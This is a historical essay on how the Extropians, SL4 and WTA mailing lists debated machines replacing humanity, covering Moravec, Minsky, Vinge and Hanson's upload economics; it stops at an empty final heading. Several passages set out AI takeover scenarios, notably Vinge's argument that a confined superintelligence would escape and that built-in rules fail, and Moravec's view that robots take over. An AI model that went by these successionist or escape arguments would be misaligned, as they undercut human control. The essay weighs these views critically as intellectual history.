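# How early online futurist communities argued about machines replacing humanity, and what became of their arguments

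## The mailing lists and the question they argued about

The Extropians list, SL4 and the World Transhumanist Association's list were email discussion groups of the 1990s and 2000s. Their members expected technology to transform human life, and many thought this would happen within decades. They argued over what should happen to people once machines became smarter than them. Some thought it could be right for such machines to replace humanity. Others dreaded that outcome, and many hoped to become machines themselves. The argument resurfaced in the 2020s, when the view that AI should inherit the future even if humans die out became known as "successionism".

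### How an email list worked

An email discussion list is an address with a program that forwards each subscriber's messages to all the others. On the Extropians list, the program also altered each message's header so that replies went to the whole list by default, according to the welcome text in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (1996). When two subscribers disagreed about robots, everyone on the list could therefore read the argument and join in.

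Subscribers could also read the list as a digest, which bundled recent messages into one long email. One *Extropians Digest* (1993), from 27 July, is about 57,000 bytes long, and another of similar size went out less than a minute earlier. The subjects that day included software piracy, the politics of the novelist William Gibson, the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not the same as understanding, and whether people could keep intelligent robots as slaves.

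Timothy May, a heavy contributor until early 1994, thought such lists were lively because they had a critical mass of participants. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) compared a busy, contentious list to a crowded bar and a polite, quiet one to an empty bar with a few drunks in it. For most of 1993 the Extropians list had more daily traffic than Cypherpunks, the cryptography list to which May was writing. Its managers tried to reduce the noise with ratings for posters and quotas on posts, but May thought these measures were worse than the noise. Traffic had dropped by mid-1994, when official figures forwarded to Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) showed 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June. It had recovered by August 2000, for which the archive's index, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day.

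A handful of regulars were much of the list's attraction. In an argument about charging for the list, Crocker (1997), in *Re: New option*, remarked that anyone could set up a mailing list overnight for free, and that subscribers wanted "the time and attention of a few people". One newcomer, Fehlinger (1999), describes in *Remembrance of things transhuman* a lifetime of science fiction, then reading *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, then stumbling on the Extropians online in 1997. The only thing Fehlinger found new there was an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, who argued that, barring disaster, superhuman intelligence was unavoidable and only decades off. Fehlinger had not decided whether to believe it, but could no longer read a newspaper story about molecular computing without thinking of it.

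### Three lists and their politics

Perry Metzger started the Extropians list in 1991, as Max More confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001). The list grew up alongside *Extropy*, a magazine that More and Tom Morrow had launched in 1988. More was a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and More set out the outlook in a short creed, the Extropian Principles. He also led the Extropy Institute, which owned the list and described it in 1997 as its most popular service.

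Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the institute, issued new rules for the list in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (Burch 1998), where he recalled that its early subscribers paid a fee and mostly knew one another away from the list. Around 1995 the institute changed the software and dropped the fee, and strangers joined. More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced a separate list for institute members and said the main one would stay open to "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike".

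The early politics were libertarian, often to the point of wanting no state at all. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, James Hughes (2012) describes the Extropians as anarcho-capitalists who expected technology to make the state irrelevant and blamed regulation for the slow progress of medicine. Hughes had helped run the World Transhumanist Association from the left, so he was not a neutral observer, but the surviving posts support his description. In the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July 1993, Robin Hanson, later an economist, reviewed a forecast in which people live on taxes from automated industry, and was sure that most subscribers would not advocate "such socialism". A profile in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) also mentions Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, comic books, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and an Extropian handshake.

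The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to make the movement more academic and open to people of any politics. Its discussion list was WTA-Talk. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and in 2009 it renamed itself Humanity+. In an otherwise useful outside account, the anthropologist Abou Farman writes that the Extropy Institute dissolved before the association began. That cannot be right, since Burch was issuing rules in the institute's name in August 1998.

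SL4, which Yudkowsky ran from about 2000, was narrower and stricter. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find a future technology. *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) describes a forerunner that restricted membership to people working to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, and excluded general debate. SL4 allowed moderated debate. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced subjects over the basics. By then Yudkowsky was also working at the Singularity Institute, a small AI research non-profit.

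The lists shared some members. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows one participant, a computer engineer, from Cypherpunks (1994–1996) to the Extropians (1997–2003), SL4 (2002–2008) and then the web forum LessWrong (from 2009). The Extropy Institute lent the server for the 2002 SL4 chat.

### The vocabulary

*Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in a 1957 essay, and More gave it its modern sense in 1990. A *posthuman* is a being far beyond present human abilities, whether it began as a human or was built from scratch. The definition leaves open whether anyone now alive will get to become one. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, finds the same ambiguity across the movement: transhumanists present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment who improve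 human beings, but they also forecast a machine intelligence that makes human beings obsolete.

The *Singularity* is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and prediction from human experience breaks down. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the image from physics, where known laws stop yielding predictions at the centre of a black hole. Extropians of the late 1990s commonly expected it around 2027, and Robert Munafo, who once sympathised with them, explains one of the calculations behind the date. World population, Munafo (2025), in *Extropianism*, points out, had roughly followed the formula

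population = C / (K − year)

with C at about 200 billion and K at about 2027. The bottom of the fraction shrinks every year, so growth keeps speeding up, and in 2027 the formula divides by zero. (For 1998 it gives 6.9 billion people, nearly a billion too many.) Nobody expected an infinite population. The Extropians read the date as the point where the trend must give way to something else, and averaged it with dates from other trends, such as the growth of computing power. Munafo's own update exposes the weakness of the method: in 1998 the sums pointed about thirty years ahead, and in 2014 they still did. Plenty of transhumanists never accepted any such date. Hughes reports that only a minority expected a Singularity by 2050.

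*Uploading* means copying or moving a human mind into a computer so that the person continues there. The usual proposal was to scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its neurons connect, and simulate the whole network. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a gradual version, the part of the book Fehlinger remembered best, in which the mind moves across without duplication or a break in consciousness. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the person would survive, and therefore whether uploading would extend a life or end it.

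### Three meanings of "replacement"

The claim that machines will replace humanity can mean that humans will die out and machines remain, that humans will live on without control over what happens, or that humans will turn themselves into machines. In July 1993, subscribers to the Extropians list could read about all three possibilities in "The Age of Robots", a draft book chapter that Moravec had sent them.

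In the passages Hanson quoted from it, people stay on Earth and vote themselves an income from the robot industries. Robots have no vote, and built-in laws bind the robot companies to human interests. No such laws apply beyond Earth, where companies that have outlived their owners compete with "Exes", people who have given up their legal standing as humans in order to grow without limit. There, the strong absorb the weak. The humans who remain are safe and rich, but they govern only Earth and have no say over what happens elsewhere.

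Some subscribers also doubted that an owner could control a single robot. One who signed as "fnerd" imagined an owner with a button that rewards a robot for obedience. Fnerd argued that the owner, button and robot make up one system, and that if the robot supplies nearly all of the system's intelligence, the owner is only a small part of it. Moravec answered that no button was needed, because the conditioning would be a program inside the robot, which would feel good whenever it judged its owner to be happy. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, replied in the 27 July digest that this might work if engineers designed a mind piece by piece, but he expected the first AIs to come from uploading or from neural networks and simulated evolution. He thought that uploads would refuse to be slaves and that a network trained by rewarding independent thought would also be hard to make servile. He could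 not think how anyone would verify that the conditioning had worked.

Hanson objected that the chapter's rules for Earth and space were too different for such similar places. If people can impose laws on robots on Earth, why not throughout the solar system? And if competition defeats those laws in space, what protects them on Earth? Moravec conceded the second point. In the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July 1993, he wrote that in the "easiest future" the robots take over as soon as they can and "biology is a dead duck". He saw the protected Earth, where humans lose control but survive, as a way to hold out a little longer before they disappear. This was a forecast, and doesn't by itself show that he approved of the outcome.

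The fullest early treatment of humans turning themselves into machines is Hanson's (1994) *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy* in which he considered what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level AI. Uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so their numbers would soar and wages would fall, while total wealth rose. Hanson expected most uploads to value their lives, even hard or short ones, and thought it better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. The minds in this future descend from human ones, but few of them live in a human body. Hughes later attacked the scenario as elitist, and he and Hanson debated it on WTA-Talk in March and April 2006.

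McCluskey welcomed one kind of replacement and feared another. Asked about the big problems ahead, he named an AI that harmed the human race, through hostility or through "the indifference we show to ants", before he and his friends could upload. He wanted to leave biology behind without being swept aside by something that had never been human, so it mattered to him which came first. Someone who believes an upload is only a copy has reason instead to prefer a dull life under robot caretakers to a brilliant future full of replicas.

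### What survives, and what it leaves out

Most of the first five years of the Extropians list is not publicly available. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers had needed the writer's permission to pass on any message, so opening the old files would mean asking "a ton of people", and concluded that the contents were "essentially lost". The next day, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, likewise said that nothing was available for the early years and that the public archive was only a couple of weeks old. After hearing that nobody had archived the early posts, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in a reply under the same title, told him to relax, since More had practically all of the posts in private and believed that at least two other people did too.

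Some of the private posts have since become public, including the digests of July 1993. Their headers show delivery to More's university address, so they presumably come from that private collection. An *Extropians Digest* of 17 July 1993 reminds readers that the list is private and that they must not forward messages, so Moravec, Hanson and McCluskey were writing for a private audience. After July 1996 anyone could read the posts, including employers. Freeman counted protection from employers among the advantages of the private list, so people may have been franker in 1993 than in 1998.

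The later record is large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and 256,000 messages over twenty years when the successor list is included. A participant in both lists estimates a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. SL4's archive remained after the list ended, and a backup copy exists. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, has put most issues of *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996 back online.

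The count of two thousand authors covers only people who wrote, and the number who only read is unknown. The closest thing to an early subscriber figure is an administrator's plan in July 1993 to move everyone to new software in batches of 30 or 40 a day, which would suit a membership in the hundreds. Private mail is also missing, partly because the rules pushed disputes off the list. Burch's 1998 rules required anyone who complained about a post to certify that they had first tried to settle the matter privately.

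There is also no good way to tell how far the loudest posters spoke for the rest. In 1993 subscribers ran a play-money market, the Hawthorne Exchange, in shares of one another's reputations. Its nightly price lists survive, but they are a doubtful measure of standing. Hal Finney, a programmer whose own shares had last sold at a respectable 10, objected at the time that nothing tied the prices to anybody's actual reputation, and predicted that the market would collapse. Message counts are little better, because a tally of posts for and against replacement would mostly reflect who had the time to write them. By More's account, Metzger was "an incredibly prolific poster" who then quit abruptly. When Wilson forwarded the low figures for 1994, he joked to May about how quiet the list had become since May left.

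## Moravec, Minsky and Vinge: the arguments the lists inherited, 1988–1998

The lists got the idea that intelligent machines would be humanity's children from Hans Moravec, who had spent the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room. By 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet. He later helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that machines would overtake people within a century, and he welcomed the prospect.

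The Extropians saw much of Moravec's later work before the public did. *Extropy* printed his *Pigs in Cyberspace* in March 1993, and his draft chapter on robots reached the list that summer. An earlier copy of the essay had circulated on Usenet with a note in which Moravec promised a sequel to *Mind Children* in about a year. The sequel came out in 1998 as *Robot*. Moravec also argued with list members directly. In March 1998 Hanson asked him whether, if computing power drives progress in AI, one should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec thought the extra power would put those few about seven years ahead, and that the political fallout would cost the field 90% of its funding.

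### Why machines would be our children

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, starts with how living things pass on what has worked. Genetic evolution is slow, and it took some three billion years of blind variation to arrive at the billion or so well-chosen bits in human DNA. Learning is faster because an animal doesn't need a new body for every experiment, and language lets a person's discoveries outlive them. Cultural change now produces in years the kind of advances that took biological evolution millions of years.

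Moravec argued that culture still needed people to carry it, but that machines did more of the work every year. He expected them eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from machine to machine, and human DNA would be "out of a job", as he wrote in *Mind Children* (extracts on the website organism.earth). He called this a genetic takeover, and used the phrase again in the title of a 1989 book chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who speculated that life began as crystals and that organic molecules first helped the crystals and later displaced them.

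Moravec regards the machines as our children because of their upbringing. In a passage of *Robot* quoted in the publisher's blurb on AbeBooks, he writes that they will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Biological children inherit their parents' genes, but most of what the parents learned dies with them, whereas a machine could inherit that learning. Moravec called such machines "mind children", a phrase still in use, as in Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026). He concludes, in the blurb's wording, that we will want our children to outdistance us.

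The first two steps are forecasts, and someone could accept both and still be appalled. Moravec gave further reasons for welcoming the change in an interview with the writer Charles Platt for *Wired*. According to Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), he thought that an ice age, a meteor or an unstable sun would eventually wipe out humans in their present form, and that thousands more years of the "same old human soap opera" would be dull anyway. He also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. But even if nobody can stop the change, that is no reason to welcome it, and the danger from meteors is as good a reason to build machines that protect people as to build machines that replace them.

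### The timetable

Moravec got his dates by comparing the retina with computer programs that do the same job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, or 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

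The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that level in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. His choice of a compromise figure has a limited effect on the forecast, because the difference between a factor of 1,000 and a factor of 100,000 is only about thirteen years of progress at that rate. His assumption that the software would be ready in time was riskier.

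He expected robots to get there in four generations, which he described in *The Age of Robots* (1993) and again in a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparable animal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moves about and handles objects, under fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns on the job which actions work |
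| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses actions in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (1993 text); 30,000,000 (1994 text) | Human | Reasons, understands language, designs its successors |

The 1993 text is probably missing a zero in the last row, since each of the other generations has about thirty times the power of the one before. By the time Moravec spoke to Platt, he expected the first generation around 2010, at the late end of its range, and thought that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. He admitted that in the 1970s he had hoped for human-level machines by the mid-1980s.

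### What happens to the parents

Moravec himself did not want to be left behind. In *After Life* he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if he had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". His solution was uploading, through a procedure in which the patient stays awake.

A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with tiny instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue and record the signals passing through it. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and adjusts it until its output nearly matches that of the real cells. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's own. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and starts on the next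 layer. In the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient opens their eyes in a new one. The button is ingenious because it lets the patient approve every step, but it can't show whether the same person comes out at the end, since an accurate enough simulation would also report that nothing had changed.

In Moravec's account, uploading makes a person's replacement gradual rather than sudden, because even a successful upload would not stay human for long. Uploads could merge memories with one another, and he expected that people would eventually remember mostly things that had happened to somebody else. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he adds an economic reason. Uploads have to earn their memory space and computing time in competition with programs that never had a body. A human mind needs a simulated body and has to turn all its data into sights and sounds, which makes it as clumsy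 as a deep-sea diver among dolphins. To keep up, the upload drops the body and then buys better mental parts from the AIs, one at a time, until what remains "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Moravec proposed that people who kept their bodies would live on pensions on a protected Earth. Hanson criticised this scheme on the list in 1993, and Moravec kept it in *Robot*. Taxes on robot companies would fund American social security, and governments would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. "We will retire the entire human race," he said in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair*. Laws built into the companies would also make them split up when they grew too large and act together against any company that went rogue. But companies competing for customers would understand people well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

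Platt pointed out that the police rules were there to deal with robots breaking the first set of rules, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He predicted that machines left in space by bankrupt companies would outgrow those on Earth and eventually want the planet. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and thought the machines would be curious enough about their ancestors to recreate them in simulation. He offered little support for this beyond the analogy with our own interest in the origins of life.

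### Minsky: no "us" and "them"

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion from the failings of the human body. In his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argues that medicine can replace worn-out organs one by one but that the brain would still hold people back. He cites experiments in which nobody retained more than about two bits of information per second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that is about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Minsky expected people to want more, and to add parts to their brains and then replace the old ones until they had become machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's description of robots as our offspring. Robots would inherit the Earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children".

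Minsky uses "children" to mean both people who replace their own brains piece by piece and minds that engineers design from nothing. A person who replaces their brain this way arguably survives the process, but a designed mind is somebody new. If designed minds inherit the Earth, we and our heirs are separate groups after all. Minsky saw that designing minds raises hard questions, such as how many to make and who should choose their character, but he didn't answer them.

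Minsky also tried his ideas on several audiences and found that at least three quarters of the people thought human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends wanted to live for centuries. The majority's view worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. Those people would presumably also turn down a new brain, and he offers them nothing like Moravec's pension.

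### Vinge: the same event as a danger

Vernor Vinge, who called the event the Singularity, took much less comfort in it. In March 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. An introduction to *What is the Singularity?* quotes him as saying that with it "the human era will be ended". In *Technological Singularity*, the version published that winter, he names physical extinction as one possibility and suggests that it may not be the scariest. Larger minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them devoted to one task to a degree that would put a person in a mental hospital.

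Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent this. He argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought confinement, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed, would fail too. He compared it to a person being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. With years of subjective time to plan, the prisoner would find a way out. Vinge also rejected built-in rules, on which Moravec's retirement plan depended. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

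Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity began. He proposed putting more effort into "intelligence amplification", or raising human ability with computers. His examples included teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better group software, and direct links between nerves and electronics. He thought this might well be easier than AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. It would also let people take part in what followed, much as McCluskey hoped to upload before a hostile AI arrived.

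Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he conceded that he could not show it. Amplified humans would form a "rather sinister elite" with our species' evolved aggression, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder. The most he could ask for was that humans become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind well. Even then, a mind that lived for ever would have to keep growing, and he doubted that it would feel much for the person it had once been. He ended by suggesting that the new era was too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. Readers could not always tell what he was predicting. Hanson, who tried to organise a discussion of the singularity for the Extropians in 1998, admitted in *Singularity* that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a specific concept in mind.

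### Objections to the analogy

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a fierce critic of his own field, said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the comparison without Weizenbaum's reasons, so it is better evidence of how strongly Weizenbaum felt than of what was wrong with the argument. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in a review. Moravec writes in *After Life* that only "human chauvinists" would prefer a genetically improved human to a robot. Moravec assumes what he needs to prove, since a preference for one's own kind is chauvinism only if there is no good reason for it.

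*Robot* met practical objections as well. Gary Chapman's 1999 Los Angeles Times column, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, describes a symposium at Indiana University that drew more than 300 people. Its organiser, Rob Kling, argued that companies build machines, and that they wanted them for narrow tasks and had little demand for general intelligence. That objection has not lasted, because the leading companies now sell general-purpose AI. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, made a more lasting point, that knowing how to split atoms doesn't mean people should build an arsenal that could destroy life.

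The most searching reply came from Paul Fernhout, who spent nine months of 1986 as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A staff member there told him forcefully that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. It frightened Fernhout that the man thought this was a good thing and had the skill to help bring it about. Fernhout wrote his answer, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, around 1992, as a graduate student in ecology and evolution, but he didn't make it public until 2008, so it played no part in the lists' arguments of the 1990s (Fernhout, 2008). When he posted it, one reader told him that it was "pretty weak" and that the Extropians had been discussing the subject for decades.

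Fernhout accepts that machines may begin as a child species, but argues that the parent species need not die out. Individual parents die because the human body lasts 120 years at most, but the species has no such limit, and many parent species have survived alongside their offshoots, often outlasting them. Parents who love their children also still want to live. His favourite example is the hydra, a brainless freshwater animal five millimetres long, which has flourished for tens of millions of years and which clever machines would have no reason to exterminate. The argument is weaker here. Hydras are safe because they want nothing that we want, and Fernhout concedes that humans and machines might compete for more of the same things. His stated worst case, in which people live in a machine civilisation as cockroaches live in cities, is milder than the extermination he fears earlier in the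 essay.

It is also unclear whether the machines would be children at all. Humans making them is not enough, since humans also made Kuipers's arsenal. Moravec relied on the machines' likeness to humans, but by his own account the likeness may not last. Away from Earth, his machines redesign themselves again and again, competition determines which designs survive, and the laws that humans gave them matter less over time. He expected decency to survive because a good reputation is useful among immortals with long memories. That gives the machines a reason to deal honestly with one another, but a much weaker reason to be kind to humans, who would have little to trade.

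Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one. The comparison would be fair if the last humans freely decided to have no human children and then died of old age, but Moravec himself forecast that the machines would take the planet.

### Finney and Fehlinger, January 2001

Subscribers to the Extropians list were still arguing about this more than twelve years after *Mind Children*. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, warned that outsiders would think subscribers monstrous for discussing human extinction so calmly. He had heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil present the Great Depression as a visible but temporary dip in a curve of economic growth, and thought a later chart of rising intelligence might show the extermination of humanity as a dip too small to notice. He gave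 Yudkowsky as an example of this attitude. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had never seen a conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, though he had changed his mind on other points and now thought making a superintelligence friendly might take extra work.

Finney defended the attitude itself. He didn't think it mattered much whether our descendants were "meat or metal". People accept that their children will outlive them, and he saw no reason for them to be horrified that their machines would. He wrote that if we honour the children of our bodies and fear the children of our minds, we must love our bodies and hate our minds. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to machines only because of what they are made of, but it doesn't answer Fernhout's point, because the rest of humanity carries on when parents die in the ordinary way. Finney attributed most of the hostility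 to people never having heard the argument, and expected more of them to accept it over time.

Fehlinger doubted it. When he mentioned an Arthur C. Clarke chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man" at school in the early 1960s, the teacher reacted with scorn, anger and something like fear. He also reminded Finney that *Robot* was not a comforting book. As he remembered it, the first Exes to reach space would pick off the newcomers and might one day hold Earth hostage.

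Others on the list objected to this too. The writer Charlie Stross said any position that required humans to get out of the way in the name of progress would offend him. Samantha Atkins saw nothing cold-blooded in transcending humanity if there was room for "stay-at-homes", and asked where Moravec had said that the early arrivals would lie in wait. Fehlinger had lent out his copy of Moravec's book, but thought it described the early arrivals eating the latecomers or putting them to work, rather than lying in wait. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, remembered Moravec describing a fast-moving market in which latecomers might have to make painful adjustments, but not suggesting that whoever became posthuman first would rule the rest.

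Judging by the 1993 draft, each of them was partly right. Moravec describes many competing powers with no single ruler, and he expects them to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger. He also writes that an entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who wait too long on Earth. A few might escape into deep space, and he likens them to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, which he compares to graduating students meeting company recruiters, "or Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

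## The Extropians before the 1998 disputes

Extropians generally hoped to become more than human themselves, rather than be replaced by others. Bostrom described transhumanists as people who want to become superintelligences, by gradually adding to their brains or by uploading. A subscriber quoted this description to the list in August 1998 (Entropyfoe, *Super intelligences*). For people with that ambition, the argument about replacement was largely about who could stop whom from changing, and whether those who didn't change would keep their property and their lives.

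### What members wanted for themselves

The journalist Jim McClellan spent a weekend with the Los Angeles Extropians for a cover story in the Observer, a British newspaper. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) reports about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. One member, Jay Prime Positive, planned to spend most of the time in "dataspace", with several bodies and several copies. Another, Regina Pancake, built props for science-fiction films and had come to the group through cryonics, which she signed up for after a car crash. More explained that Extropians cared about the environment because they expected to be around for a long time. "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about," he said. "It's ourselves." Moravec started from nearly the opposite sentiment, since he wanted humanity to take pride in its mechanical children.

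More had changed his own name from Max O'Connor in the same spirit. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes cites Ed Regis's 1994 reporting on the group, which quotes More as saying that his goal was "always to improve, never to be static".

Critics of the time mostly accused the Extropians of wanting too much for themselves. According to Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the *Wired* writer Paulina Borsook accused More of selfishness, elitism and escapism in a 1996 online debate, and the critic Mark Dery coined "body-loathing" for the wish to escape the flesh. More had already told McClellan that he liked his body a great deal, and that people who uploaded would want new bodies with more effective brains. He also insisted that the benefits would reach everyone in the long run, which McClellan compared to Thatcherite trickle-down. McClellan teased the Extropians, but he never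 suggested that they wanted humanity to die out.

### The Extropian Principles

More revised his creed several times. In July 1996 he posted a version for newer subscribers who might never have read the creed. That version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), lists five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

Under self-transformation, he names uploading as one possible way to conquer death, by moving a personality into "superior embodiments". Under intelligent technology, he expects people to evolve alongside "the products of our minds" and eventually merge with them. He mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of technologies that he says will speed up the transformation, and he never mentions a separate successor to humanity.

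Spontaneous order is the libertarian part of Extropian thought. More wanted free markets instead of central planning, and thought society was evolving away from both democracy and authoritarianism, towards power shared among independent agents. Extropians, he wrote, seek "neither to rule others nor to be ruled", and they reject coercion even for the "good of the whole". Under this principle, a government may not stop someone from uploading because it considers the procedure unsafe, and a person who uploads may not force a neighbour to follow or take the neighbour's house.

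The next version came out in the autumn of 1998. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) told the mailing list that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order". He had also considered calling a new principle "Self-Ownership", but chose "Self-Direction" because he thought ownership was mainly a political idea. In the finished text, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", a line Moravec could have written. But he also says that people decide for themselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same", and he asks for "trade not domination". He expected people to move beyond the human stage individually and by choice.

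These rules protect people who stay biological from attack, but they don't guarantee anyone a living. More doesn't discuss what happens to a person who keeps their property but can no longer sell their labour. He resists officials judging the safety of experiments that people perform on themselves, but he is vague about dangers to other people. He favours "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies without explaining who would stop a careless developer.

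Subscribers accepted the voluntary principle, sometimes with odd conditions. In December 1996 one advised the others to present uploading only as an option for those who wanted it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was better publicity, and said that anyone who still wanted a physical body "once superintelligent" would undoubtedly be allowed to keep it. He thought everyone would by then be smart enough to find the correct choice obvious. On this view, people would choose whether to remain human only after becoming superintelligent. Sandberg wrote in May 1998 that no "transcension board" would review applications, and that people who adopted the new tools and could use them would go ahead. He thought the process would probably continue whether or not it was fair, so the useful question was how to bring it a little closer to "our own values".

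### Hanson's economics of uploading

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson worked out what might result from a great many voluntary choices of this kind. Moravec, Vinge, More and Finney commented on drafts, and Hanson says many of the discussions behind the article took place on the list.

He assumed that designing an intelligent program from scratch would be extremely hard. Engineers might then have computers as powerful as a brain long before they knew how to program one to think. Uploading avoids this problem, because a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. In the same way, engineers would have to understand individual brain cells, but not how the whole brain thinks.

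Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has uploaded and is deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would start with none of her possessions, and perhaps with a debt for its own brain and body. She agrees if she thinks it would still find life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs for such a life, she has reason to keep making copies. Fees fall to the lowest amount that any such upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her. Copies can also borrow money to train for other trades.

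Hanson gives no wage figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose everyone earns $50,000 a year. An upload needs $4,000 a year for electricity and hardware rental, and considers life worth living on $5,000. Copying continues until wages fall to $5,000. At that point there are 100 uploads for each biological person, and their cheap labour has made companies and land ten times as profitable.

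| | Wages before and after | Dividends before and after | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological person with average shares | $50,000 → $5,000 | $10,000 → $100,000 | $60,000 → $105,000 |
| Biological person with no shares | $50,000 → $5,000 | none | $50,000 → $5,000 |
| One upload | $5,000 (after only) | none | $5,000 (after only) |

Anyone who began with more than $5,000 a year in dividends comes out ahead. The average shareholder can stop working and still be much richer than before. A person without shares earns too little for a human to live on, though an upload could. Total income, counting the uploads' wages, has risen from $60,000 to $605,000 for each biological person, but biological people receive only about 17% of it. Hanson advised readers who did not want to be copied to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage".

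He therefore told people to spread their savings widely, and even to sell part of their future wages in exchange for other assets. He admitted that many wouldn't do it and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake. Politicians could respond with his tax on uploads, which in the invented example would take $100 a year from each upload and pay every biological person $10,000. Copying would then stop a little sooner, so the economy would grow more slowly. Hanson notes that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. He also thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. With 100 uploads to every biological voter, the pension would depend on the uploads' goodwill or on denying them the vote.

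### Selection among the copies

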